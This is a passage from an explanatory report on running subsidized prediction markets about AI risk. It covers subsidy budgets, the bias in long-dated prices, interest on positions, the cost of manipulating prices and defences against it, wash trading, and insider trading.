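| Forecasts from a panel and from AI systems, for comparison | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $136,160 | $103,968 |

The sponsor should expect to get about $32,000 back and to lose to traders less than a fifth of what it spends. The rest of the spending is easy to underestimate. Brodey's pilot, for example, paid $800 for programming but also relied on about 40 hours of unpaid work. The same $19,000 or so would fund liquidity rewards of $30 a day in each of the three markets for about seven months.

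The research payments make up for the low b. Each researcher receives $2,000, can trade on the findings, and publishes them two weeks later. This is far cheaper than raising b to $97,000, though it reaches only people the sponsor can find. *how ai will save prediction markets* questions why anyone should subsidize a market when they could pay the informed traders directly. It cites an analysis in which about 3% of Polymarket accounts took more than 30% of all gains. But those accounts are easier to identify after they have won, and the market is one way to find them.

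After six months, the sponsor can decide where to add money. If traders with good evidence keep moving a price as far as they can afford to, a higher b will let them earn more. Doubling b would require another $9,163 for the hacking test if its price is still 40 cents, and another $29,957 for the incident market if a serious incident is still priced at 5 cents. If hardly anyone has traded, the next $10,000 would be better spent on five more research payments.

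## Keeping long-dated prices accurate

Buying No on the incident contract at 95 cents returns at most 1.7% a year until the end of 2029. Even a trader who is certain there will be no incident would earn more from a savings account that pays 4%. The return that money could have earned elsewhere is called its opportunity cost.

### Prices that nobody gains by correcting

Suppose every trader puts the chance of an incident at 5%, cares only about average winnings and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over three years, a dollar invested elsewhere grows to G = 1.04³, or about $1.125. A Yes contract pays 5 cents on average, so buying it beats the alternative only below 5/1.125 = 4.4 cents. A No contract pays 95 cents on average, so it has to cost less than 95/1.125 = 84.5 cents, which means a Yes price above 15.5 cents. In general, if everyone believes the probability is p, nobody gains by trading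 while the price of Yes is between

p/G and 1 − (1 − p)/G.

This no-trade band is about 11 cents wide whatever the belief, but it is centered on the belief only at 50%. At 5%, it runs from 0.6 cents below the belief to 10.5 cents above it, because a No buyer ties up 19 times as much money as a Yes buyer. The price can therefore make a small risk look large. If everyone thought the chance of an incident was 1 in 1,000, Yes could still stay at 11 cents, and no one would have a reason to push it down.

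A subsidized market maker does not remove this problem. With b at $10,000, someone who believes a false rumor can push the incident contract from 5 to 15 cents by spending $1,112. Pushing it back to 5 cents requires buying $10,986 worth of No contracts. If the true probability is 5%, the trader who corrects the price can expect to make $507 by the end of 2029, while the same money would earn $1,372 at 4% annual interest.

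The band narrows as the payment date approaches, even if beliefs stay at 5%.

| Time until payment | Prices at which nobody gains by trading |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.4¢ to 15.5¢ |
| 2 years | 4.6¢ to 12.2¢ |
| 1 year | 4.8¢ to 8.7¢ |
| 3 months | 5.0¢ to 5.9¢ |

An overpriced contract can thus drift down for years for purely financial reasons, and an onlooker might think that AI was becoming safer.

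Waiting for a ruling delays payment further. The draft rules give the judging panel until 31 July 2030, which widens the opening band to between 4.3 and 17.5 cents. In January 2030, even if everyone knew that nothing had happened, No would be worth only about 97.7 cents because it might not pay until July, leaving Yes at 2.3. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) finds similar discounts in actual prices, both on distant claims that are nearly certain to pay and on contracts awaiting settlement after the event. The sponsor could let the panel settle in January if nobody has reported a possible incident, but the ruling would then exclude anything a company disclosed that spring.

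### Two models of the bias

In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) added time discounting to Manski's model, in which each trader stakes a whole budget on one side. Their traders value a later payment less than an immediate one, so people whose beliefs are close to the price don't trade. On the incident contract, nobody would buy No while Yes cost less than 11.1 cents.

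Trading is even harder when each buyer needs another trader to take the other side. A Yes buyer and a No buyer together tie up a dollar that could have earned 12.5 cents elsewhere, so both can expect to come out ahead only if their beliefs differ by more than 12.5 percentage points. If everyone's estimate was between zero and 10%, an order book for the incident contract would have no trades. An automated market maker would still let the more worried traders buy Yes, but it cannot make No attractive to the less worried ones.

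Page and Clemen show that if beliefs cluster around a single low value, the delay drives away more No buyers than Yes buyers, and the price rises. At high prices the reverse happens. Long delays therefore push prices towards 50 cents, which makes unlikely events look too likely and likely events too unlikely. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias.

Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* makes a similar argument about risk-averse traders, who bet more when their beliefs are further from the price. If Yes costs 5 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 6% expects a 20% return on Yes over three years, while someone who thinks it is 4% expects only 1.1% on No. Both disagree with the market by one percentage point, but only the first expects to beat the 12.5% available elsewhere.

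*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) extends Antweiler's model to traders who have different attitudes to risk and can also invest in stocks. For an event with a 5% chance and a two-year wait, the extended model predicts a price of about 11.5 cents.

### What real prices show

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money exchange. If prices were accurate probabilities, contracts bought at 20 cents would pay out 20% of the time. They paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts bought at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. The bias was much larger in political markets (10.9% and 92.8%) and slight elsewhere. It was stronger when more than 100 days remained. The amount of trading made no significant difference, so a sponsor can't assume that more trading would reduce the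 bias.

The Intrade data are less informative about contracts like the incident contract. All the markets that lasted longer than 107 days were about sports or politics, and none lasted two years. Prices also became more accurate close to zero and $1, although the model predicts that nobody would trade at those prices. Page and Clemen suggest that the people who did may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the forecast.

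Evidence from current platforms is similar. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that long-horizon prices are too close to 50 cents in every subject area on Kalshi and in the three areas it could compare on Polymarket. But it estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution has about an 83% chance of paying out. A week's interest at 4% a year is less than 0.1%, so something besides opportunity cost must be keeping such prices low.

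At prices near that of the incident contract, the average error on Polymarket looks small. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that purchases above 2 and below 10 cents lost 4.1% on average, weighting every contract equally. At that rate, a 5-cent contract would be worth about 4.8 cents. In other samples, including some limited to earlier purchases, this average was sometimes positive, though returns on all purchases pooled together stayed negative. The no-trade band shows how large an error could persist, but most errors may be much smaller.

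### An experiment with simulated traders

It is hard to measure how much of the bias in real markets comes from waiting, because distant events also tend to be harder to forecast. Maresca therefore ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2. The event in each market had a true probability of either 5% or 95%. Every trader started with $10,000 and privately saw the results of 200 random draws at that probability, so a trader who saw 12 successes would estimate about 6%. The traders then traded through an order book for ten rounds.

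Half the markets resolved in four days and the other half in two years. Traders in the two-year markets could instead put their money in a safe asset that returned 8% over the period or a risky one that returned 20% on average. Half the markets of each length paid interest on traders' positions at the safe asset's rate.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
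|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |
| Average volume traded | $135,239 | $120,057 | $157,395 |

The longer wait increased the error by 0.72 percentage points, compared with the roughly 6 points the extended Antweiler model predicted. Paying interest removed about 83% of the 0.72-point increase. It also brought most of the missing money back into the market, but did not clearly narrow the final gap between buying and selling prices.

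The accuracy result is sensitive to how the price is measured. It uses the price of the last trade, as Kalshi does. When Maresca instead used the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers, the effect of a longer wait on the final price fell to 0.40 points, and neither that effect nor the benefit of interest was still statistically significant. Averaged over all ten rounds, the wait still had a significant effect of 0.25 points. The fall in participation was far too large to depend on such choices.

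Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, since much of the apparent error in long-dated markets could reflect genuine uncertainty. Such uncertainty doesn't explain the Intrade results well, because events priced at 20 cents should still happen 20% of the time. Maresca also compares the simulated effect with a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points that he attributes to Intrade markets with more than 100 days left. But 4.7 points is the error Page and Clemen report for 20-cent contracts across all horizons, and 10.9% is how often 20-cent political contracts paid out. The simulated events also had probabilities of 5% and 95% rather than 20%, and the Intrade bias was smaller at those prices.

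Simulated traders can show how a stated financial incentive affects buyers who understand it. They are less useful for predicting how many people would trade. All ten simulated traders were present from the start, had good evidence for free and had only one market to think about. Maresca had already dropped cautious traders, who hardly took part in trial runs. None of the traders actually waited two years, needed the money for something else or lost interest. The long wait on a real AI contract may also stop people from looking for evidence, and the simulation leaves that out.

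### Paying interest on positions

The simplest remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 at 4.05% and now pays 3.50%, a rate it can change at any time. The interest applies to cash and to open positions on any subject, including contracts on AI. To earn it, traders must be in the United States and keep an average monthly balance of at least $250.

Polymarket pays 4% a year, but only in markets it selects. Its earlier documentation listed 13 eligible events, all about elections, leaders staying in office or a ceasefire in Ukraine. The newer documentation keeps the rate and the restriction, so a sponsor would have to ask Polymarket to include the incident contract.

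If the price stays steady and traders leave the interest in their accounts, 3.5% a year adds up to 10.9% of a position's value over three years. Traders who could have earned 12.5% elsewhere over those three years then lose only 1.6% by waiting, and the no-trade band shrinks to between 4.9 and 6.5 cents. It shrinks much less if traders could earn more elsewhere.

| What traders could earn elsewhere | No interest | 3.5% interest | 4% interest |
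|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 4.4¢ to 15.5¢ | 4.9¢ to 6.5¢ | No band |
| 7% a year | 4.1¢ to 22.5¢ | 4.5¢ to 14.9¢ | 4.5¢ to 13.7¢ |
| 10% a year | 3.8¢ to 28.6¢ | 4.1¢ to 22.3¢ | 4.1¢ to 21.2¢ |

Intrade's experience suggests that the lower rows matter. It paid a bank's interest rate on balances above $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found a larger bias in long-dated markets. They point out that a skilled trader who makes 2% per trade earns more than 10% from five trades in a row, and gives that up by holding one contract for a year. Kalshi itself now offers a more lucrative use for the money by paying 7% on funds behind qualifying positions in perpetual futures, which are bets on asset prices with no expiry date.

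A sponsor can't offer 10% interest on the incident contract, because anyone could buy one Yes and one No for a dollar and collect the interest without taking any risk or making a forecast. If the sponsor paid only on the difference between a trader's Yes and No holdings, two friends could each take one side and still collect the interest with no combined risk. The rate therefore has to stay close to what safe investments pay.

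Interest at that level can cost the sponsor very little. If the sponsor runs the market and keeps traders' money in Treasury bills that yield 4%, the yield covers the interest. Without that income, 4% interest on 100,000 Yes and 100,000 No contracts would cost the sponsor $4,000 a year, because the Yes and No prices add up to a dollar. Over three years that comes to $12,000, about six times the $1,985 that the sponsor of the incident contract should expect to lose through the market maker. On Kalshi, raising the rate from 3.5% to 4% would cost the sponsor $500 a year for the same number of contracts, if the exchange allowed it.

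In the example of the false rumor, the trader who corrected the price would end up more than $500 ahead of the savings account on average, instead of $865 behind. Interest on both sides of the bet would total about $484 a year.

### Holding the collateral in shares

Antweiler proposes that the market operator attract people who would otherwise own shares by investing traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk. But a contract promises a fixed number of dollars. If a No buyer's 95 cents is in shares that fall by a fifth, only 76 cents remains to pay the winner.

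The operator could avoid the shortfall by settling in shares of an index fund instead of dollars. The two sides would put up 0.05 and 0.95 of a share, and the winner would receive a whole one. Traders who planned to own the fund anyway would lose nothing by waiting. However, a serious AI incident might cause a stock market crash. If fund shares would be worth 30% less after an incident than without one, traders who believed the chance was 5% would pay only 3.6% of a share for Yes. This is a milder version of the problem that money loses its value after a catastrophe. Treasury bills mostly avoid it, so they are the better choice for the incident contract, even though they attract fewer investors.

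Exchanges could also let traders put up less money. In March 2026, a Kalshi affiliate obtained a license to offer margin trading, in which customers trade partly on credit. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) reports that the CFTC still had to approve changes to the exchange's rules. A Polymarket affiliate applied for a similar license in July, according to The Block's *Polymarket files applications to offer regulated margin trading in US*. A letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) urges the CFTC to ban margin trading on event contracts, particularly where it involves lending to ordinary customers.

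Margin works poorly for the incident contract. A trader who put up 20 cents towards a 95-cent No contract would owe the other 75 cents as soon as an incident happened, and the price would not fall gradually first to give the lender warning. A prudent exchange would therefore require nearly the full 95 cents upfront.

### Ladders and bets on a later price

A sponsor could replace one long contract with a series of shorter ones, such as a separate contract on a serious incident in each of the next three years. This frees traders' money sooner, but each contract then covers a less likely event. A 5% risk spread evenly over three years is about 1.7% a year, and the no-trade band for a one-year contract on that risk runs from 1.6 to 5.5 cents. The price can still be more than three times what the risk justifies, as it can on the three-year contract.

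Ladders work better for milestones that are about as likely as not to be reached within a year, such as an AI system passing a certain hacking test. At a probability of 50%, the band for a one-year contract is only 48.1 to 51.9 cents. The sponsor could use a series of such contracts to track whether danger is growing, and keep a single long contract on the disaster itself.

A ladder for rare events also ties up a lot of collateral if all its contracts are open at once. Someone who expects no incident before 2030 would have to buy No for 2027, 2028 and 2029, for about $2.95 in total. If each contract covers the *first* incident happening in that year, at most one of these bets can lose, so the exchange can return $2 immediately. Polymarket has a conversion feature of this kind, and *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* finds that it reduces the discount on long-dated contracts.

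Another contract could pay, at the end of 2027, the incident contract's average price that December. Traders would wait one year instead of three, but they would be forecasting a price, including its errors. If they expected the incident contract to be stuck at 12 cents, they would value the new contract at 12 cents too. A chain of three such one-year contracts could reach 15.5 cents, the same maximum as the original contract, because each contract can add its own error to the next one's.

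The sponsor can reduce the error from the one-year wait by making the payout more sensitive to the December price. For example, the contract could pay nothing if that price is zero, $1 if it is 20 cents or more, and a proportional amount in between. An expected price of 5 cents would make the contract worth 25 cents, and each dollar of collateral would support five times as large a bet on the price. The no-trade band, converted back to the incident contract's price, would narrow from 4.8–8.7 cents to 4.8–5.6 cents. But an incident during 2027 would count as a price of only 20 cents, so the sponsor would need a separate one-year contract to cover that risk.

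## Protecting the price from manipulation

Some people would pay to make the incident contract's price wrong. An AI developer lobbying against a new testing rule would like Yes at 2 cents, while a group campaigning for the rule would like it at 10 cents or more. An investor about to sell shares in AI companies would also prefer a low price, and someone betting against those shares would prefer a high one. They can all afford to lose money on the contract if the false price earns them more elsewhere.

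Manipulation is more tempting when a decision depends automatically on the price. Suppose a regulator orders extra testing whenever Yes trades above 10 cents, the right price is 12 cents, and the testing would cost a developer $2 million. With b at $10,000, the developer can lower Yes to 9.9 cents by spending $1,924 on No contracts, and should expect to lose only about $23 on them. The regulator would do better to treat a high price as a reason to investigate, or to increase testing gradually as the price rises, so that a small change in price has little effect.

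### What a false price costs

To push the incident contract from 5 to 2 cents, a manipulator has to buy 9,474 No contracts for $9,163. The manipulator makes $311 if there is no incident and loses the $9,163 if there is one. If the chance of an incident really is 5%, the average loss is about $163. Pushing the price from 5 up to 10 cents loses about as much on average but ties up only $541, because Yes contracts cost much less than No contracts.

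The table assumes that the correct probability is 5%. Its last two columns are for a trader who restores the price to 5 cents and holds the contracts until the end of 2029.

| Price after the push | Manipulator's stake | Manipulator's average loss | Stake needed to restore 5¢ | Average return on that stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1¢ | $16,094 | $413 | $412 | 100% |
| 2¢ | $9,163 | $163 | $311 | 52% |
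| 10¢ | $541 | $167 | $6,931 | 2.4% |
| 20¢ | $1,719 | $939 | $13,863 | 6.8% |

A manipulator who pushed the price to 2 cents and held the No contracts for three years would also give up about $1,144 in interest at 4%. Most manipulators would not need to hold them that long. If nobody else trades, they can sell the contracts back to the market maker for exactly what they paid, so keeping the price at 2 cents for the week of a committee vote would cost about $7 in interest.

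Manipulation costs more when other traders correct the price. If the manipulator sells all 9,474 No contracts at once after the price has returned to 5 cents, the sale brings in about $8,714, for a certain loss of about $449, and leaves Yes at 12 cents. A manipulator who wants to keep the price at 2 cents has to buy again after every correction. Each round ties up another $9,163 and adds $163 to the average loss, which goes to whoever made the correction.

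Traders have much less incentive to correct a price that is too high than one that is too low. A price of 10 cents is inside the no-trade band, where traders would earn more from a savings account than from correcting the price. Unless traders earn interest on their positions, campaigners can therefore exaggerate the risk more easily than developers can hide it.

A higher b raises the cost of an attack and the profit from correcting it by the same factor. With b at $97,000, pushing the price to 2 cents takes about $88,900, and whoever restores it earns about $1,580 on average. More people would watch the market for a profit of that size. But the return per dollar stays the same, so a higher b does not make correcting a price of 10 cents more worthwhile. Paying interest on positions does make that correction more worthwhile, but it also spares the developer most of the cost of holding No.

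### Getting a false price into the news

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimated how much one-sided trading usually accompanies a five-point price move. The median was $21,773 across the contracts where they could detect an effect, and $8,144 for technology contracts. They also searched 6,990 news articles from 2024 and 2025 for quoted odds, and found that journalists quoted a market within a week of only about 1.4% of sudden five-point moves.

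Journalists rarely quoted the markets that were cheap to move. The cost of moving a market's price, divided by the chance of a citation, was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets. Ibrahim and Zaki note that campaigns, industry groups and governments routinely spend more than that on less credible channels. The true cost is lower still, because the trader is left with contracts that can be sold.

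This obscurity gives less protection to a market that a sponsor sets up for policymakers, who may read the price directly. A trader could double that price from 5 to 10 cents with $541.

A manipulator may not need to trade. A forged report of an AI accident, for example, could persuade honest traders to move the price with their own money. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) reports on a stunt with a fake poll before the US midterm elections, though it may not have been an attempt to rig a market.

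### The case that manipulators improve accuracy

Hanson and Oprea argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that manipulation can make a price more accurate. In their model, traders can pay for information about the event, and a manipulator gains by moving the price towards a private target. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at their best estimate.

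If everyone knows that the manipulator usually wants a low price, market makers allow for the selling they expect, so only the unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading moves the price. Informed traders profit by trading against that part. The extra profit gives more people a reason to pay for information, which can reduce the price's average error.

If a developer pushed the incident contract's price to 2 cents once a month for three years, and other traders restored it each time, the developer would lose about $5,900 to them on average. That is nearly three times what the sponsor expects to lose through the market maker.

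The argument assumes that traders know somebody may be manipulating the price, have a good idea of that person's aims, and have enough money to trade against them. It also assumes the extra profits are large enough to pay for better information. In a thin AI market, there may be nobody watching the price. The first person to correct a push to 2 cents earns $163 just for believing that 5% was right, so the profit rewards watching the price more than doing research.

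Outsiders also can't tell why a developer is buying No. It may be trying to hide a risk, or its latest safety tests may have gone well. Anyone who trades against it may be trading against the best-informed trader in the market, so people who are supposed to profit by correcting the price may expect to lose money instead. In the simulated markets of *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), concentrated wealth and noisy information help produce persistent distortions, and a small AI market is likely to have both.

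### Random pushes on Manifold

According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers have largely concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate. The largest field experiment is less reassuring.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. In one group they bought Yes shares until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, in another they bought No shares until it had fallen by 5, and they left the third alone. Moving each price cost at most 200 mana, then worth $2. If other traders had fully reversed these changes, the price gap between the first two groups would have closed.

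| Time since the push | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | About 7.3 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The last figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved. Without them, the gap after 60 days was 5.9 points.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow recovery with a model of cautious traders who stake only part of their wealth against a price they think is wrong. In a simulation with 11 such traders, only about 40% of a push ever disappeared. Traders may also learn from the price. If they all treat a push as new information and adopt the resulting price entirely as their own belief, the push never fades.

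Some markets recovered faster than others.

| Trait of the market | Gap closed after a week, with the trait | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% |
| More comments than the median | 31% | 16% |
| More total trading than the median | 31% | 19% |

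Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the traits were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the faster recovery. The pattern still makes sense, because somebody who traded yesterday will probably notice a strange price today, and a forecast on another site gives traders a reason to doubt that price.

The follow-up used 110 Manifold markets that traded in a currency users could redeem for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed these prices up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The resulting 8-point gap between the two groups shrank but remained on each of the six days before Manifold suspended most of the markets. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets that had traded in the previous 24 hours, the gap closed by 43% in the cash markets and 51% in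 the play-money ones.

The incident contract would not have qualified for either experiment. The first excluded questions that resolved after 2025, and the second excluded questions that resolved after 2026. Rasooly and Rozzi note that markets with very distant dates may be relatively easy to manipulate. Their limit on the cost of each push also removed many markets with prices near zero or 100%. A five-point push would be more conspicuous at those prices (it would double a 5-cent price, for example), and they suspect that very large pushes are less persuasive. However, they made only one trade in each market, and a determined manipulator could trade every week.

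### Racetracks and elections

Prices recovered faster in earlier field tests. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed large bets on particular horses and canceled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Horse races happen every day and finish quickly, so bettors probably agree on roughly what the odds should be.

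In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) made 15 bets in two linked Iowa Electronic Markets on the 2000 US presidential election and likewise found no lasting effect. Fifteen bets are too few to detect a distortion that fades slowly. Rhode and Strumpf also studied early twentieth-century US betting markets, in which politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look stronger. Before a state election in Berlin in 1999, a party openly asked its supporters to push up its price. These cases show that people try to manipulate markets, but nobody knows what the prices would have been without these attempts.

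Unlike a horse race, an AI-risk contract has an outcome that is years away, and there are no earlier incidents from which traders could learn the right odds. The Manifold results are therefore the better guide for this contract.

### Laboratory markets and mistrust

In a laboratory, researchers know the true answer and can pay some traders to mislead the rest. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders a bonus that depended on the median price. The other traders adjusted for the bias, and the manipulators did not make prices less accurate. In Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), observers used the prices to make forecasts. When manipulators were present, the prices contained no information, and inexperienced observers tended to forecast the opposite of the truth.

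Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied how people use a market price they suspect has been manipulated. In each round, one of three possible states was true. Four of the eight traders learned that one state was false, and the other four learned the other false state, so together they knew the answer. After two minutes of trading, four managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 points if they chose the right policy, lost 400 if they chose a wrong one, and earned 100 if they kept the status quo. In some rounds, two of the traders would each earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

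Without manipulators, the highest price identified the true state in more than 90% of rounds. With manipulators, it did so in 75% of rounds when everyone knew they were present, and in 68% when people knew only that there was a 50% chance they were present. Even at 68%, always following the highest price would earn about 144 points on average, more than the status quo. But the managers often ignored the market or voted against it, and when there were manipulators, they earned less than if they had never looked at prices.

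When manipulators could have been present but weren't, suspicion alone also cost the managers 37% of what they could have earned. Choo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) in which some participants had a reason to mislead the others. Markets produced better answers than group discussions, but participants and outside observers trusted the discussions more.

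The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reports concerns that voters will trust election odds too much and then baselessly blame fraud when the result differs. A sponsor therefore has to show readers how it protects the price, because the subsidy is wasted if nobody trusts the forecast, even if it is accurate.

### Fake trading

A manipulator can make a false price look more credible by wash trading, which means buying and selling without really changing one's position, for example between two accounts that belong to the same person. US law prohibits wash trading.

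Most wash traders probably have some goal other than distorting the forecast. Polymarket users expected the company to give away a new cryptocurrency token, perhaps in proportion to past trading, which gave them a reason to inflate their activity. This was easy because, until at least late 2025, the platform charged no trading fees and did not check identities. Fake volume could also draw attention to a contract, since Polymarket's home page ranked markets by the previous day's trading.

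Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, estimated how much of Polymarket's volume was fake. They first scored each account by how often it closed its positions. Honest traders also close positions often, so the researchers then repeatedly adjusted each score towards those of the account's trading partners. Accounts that often closed positions and traded mostly with others that did the same ended up with high scores, and the researchers counted trades between them as probable wash trades.

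This method flagged nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume up to October 2025 as probably fake. The flagged share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. It was 45% in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

Other estimates of wash trading vary widely. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Chaos Labs put the share at around a third. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a median of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets and a maximum of 22.2%. These figures are lower bounds because they include only self-trades and immediate round trips. The median can also be low when most of the fake trading is in a few markets. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) summarizes a Wired investigation that found $284 million of questionable trades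 on Ethiopia's election. In a Romanian election market, researchers at times flagged 99.6% of the volume as suspected wash trading. Polymarket told Wired that it had blocked the accounts behind the Ethiopian trades.

Yash Kanoria, who worked on the network study, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. The Manifold results therefore don't show that a market with a lot of recent trading will correct itself if that trading is one person's accounts passing contracts back and forth.

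An LMSR without fees is especially easy to abuse. Anyone can push the incident contract from 5 to 10 cents and back at no cost, adding $1,082 to the recorded volume each time. Doing this a thousand times would make a dormant market appear to have traded more than $1 million. With a 1% fee, those trades would cost more than $10,000, while a researcher who honestly moved the price to 10 cents would pay about $5 in fees.

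Legitimate subsidies can also look suspicious. In September, Kalshi (2026) denied rumors of wash trading in its perpetual futures and explained how its liquidity incentives work. A sponsor can avoid such suspicion by publishing the cost of moving the price instead of trading volume. Raising the incident contract's price by a cent costs $106, and lowering it by a cent costs $2,231. The sponsor could also usefully publish how many identity-verified people traded in the past week.

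### Averaging prices over time

Publishing a 30-day average price reduces the effect of brief manipulation. If someone pushes Yes from 5 to 10 cents for a day, the average rises by less than 0.2 cents. To raise the average by the full 5 cents, they would have to hold the price at 10 cents for 30 days, which gives other traders time to respond.

The average also reacts slowly to real news. If new evidence raised the price from 5 cents to 30 cents overnight, the average would be 5.8 cents after a day and 10.8 cents after a week. The sponsor should therefore publish the current price next to the average, and use the average for decisions that can wait.

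Averaging the price over time does little against a push whose effect lasts. About two thirds of the gap between the Manifold groups remained after 30 days, so a single push would have shifted a 30-day average by more than three points.

### Comparing the price with other forecasts

The sponsor can also ask a panel of specialists for a forecast each month, before they see the market price. If the panel's median is 5% and Yes trades at 10 cents, readers know either somebody has new evidence or the price is wrong. An outside forecast also gives traders something to rely on besides the price, which may be why Manifold questions recovered faster when they were also on Metaculus. The $10,000 that the earlier sample budget set aside for comparison forecasts would pay for a small panel.

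Traders may copy the panel, in which case the market would look stable but add nothing to the panel's forecast. Manipulators could also lobby the panelists. The sponsor should therefore disclose the panelists' financial interests and publish the spread of their forecasts, so that one extreme answer is easy to spot.

### A reserve fund for corrections

A fund that trades against suspicious moves could correct prices that private traders leave alone. Restoring the incident contract from 2 to 5 cents would take only $311, but undoing a push to 10 cents would take $6,931, nearly 13 times what the manipulator spent. Someone with $5,410 could repeat the push ten times and tie up $69,310 of the fund's money.

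The fund would also lose money whenever it mistook an informed trader for a manipulator. If 10% was the right forecast, pushing the price back to 5 cents would cost the fund about $207 on average and remove the information the sponsor was paying for. The sponsor could let the fund trade only when the price has been at least double the panel's forecast for a week and nobody can point to new evidence. Someone independent should manage the fund and publish every trade, because a sponsor that secretly moved the price would also be manipulating the market.

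Paying interest on positions is usually a better use of the money, because the sponsor does not have to judge who is right.

### Disclosing large positions

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so Ibrahim and Zaki could measure the buying and selling behind each price move. They recommend that other platforms release past prices, volumes and the overall balance of buying and selling, which would allow similar checks without exposing individual traders.

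Naming large traders would help readers interpret the price. If readers knew that one AI company held most of the No contracts, they could take its interests into account. But employees and researchers with good evidence might not trade if they could be named. Disclosure could even help a company manipulate the price, because other traders might assume it knew something and copy its trades.

A sponsor that uses the LMSR can keep traders anonymous and publish a second price that excludes the largest holder's contracts. This price is easy to calculate because the formula depends only on the total numbers of Yes and No contracts. If a single trader's 9,474 No contracts had pushed the price from 5 to 2 cents, the second price would still be 5 cents. Readers would see that the fall came from one person, who might be a manipulator or the only trader with new evidence. A manipulator could hide by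 splitting the contracts among ten accounts, so the second price is useful only if the market checks traders' identities.

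## Handling insiders and traders who can change the outcome

An engineer who has seen the logs of a near miss at an AI company knows more than any outsider about how the incident contract will resolve. If the engineer trades, the price becomes more accurate, which is what the sponsor is paying for. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi used to court people with inside information for this reason. But the engineer may be breaking a promise to an employer, and other people may stop trading if they expect to lose money to insiders.

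### How one insider can take the subsidy

Suppose a developer plans to announce on Friday that its AI system caused a $1.2 billion loss. On Thursday evening, with Yes still at 5 cents, an employee spends $29,444 on 58,889 Yes contracts, which raises the price to 95 cents. The contracts later pay $58,889, for a profit of $29,444. The market maker can lose at most $29,957, so this trade leaves $513 for all other traders combined, and the sponsor learns the news only a few hours early.

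The same employee would have been worth paying if the company had planned to keep the incident secret, or if the employee had traded months before the announcement. The value of an insider's trade to the sponsor depends mostly on how long the public would otherwise have waited for the information, but the LMSR pays the same amount however long that wait is.

Someone who had bought Yes before the insider traded would keep their profit, because later trades don't change what a contract pays. The insider's trade hurts people who are still doing their research. In an earlier example, a month of research was worth about $122 to a trader on average. If there is an even chance that an insider will trade on the same facts first, that month is worth only about $61, so fewer people will start the research.

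In an order book, insiders take money directly from whoever is quoting prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an incident has happened. One Yes buyer in 20 knows that it has, and the other 19 know nothing beyond the 5% forecast. A seller then has to charge 9.75 cents to break even. Ordinary buyers may refuse to pay that. Insiders would then make up a larger share of the remaining buyers, and the seller would have to charge even more. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that uninformed users may leave if they believe they are continually trading against insiders.

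### The OpenAI dismissal and the Google charges

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over trading on prediction markets (the report is quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with outside markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI has not named the person or described the trades. Wired called it the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone for this.

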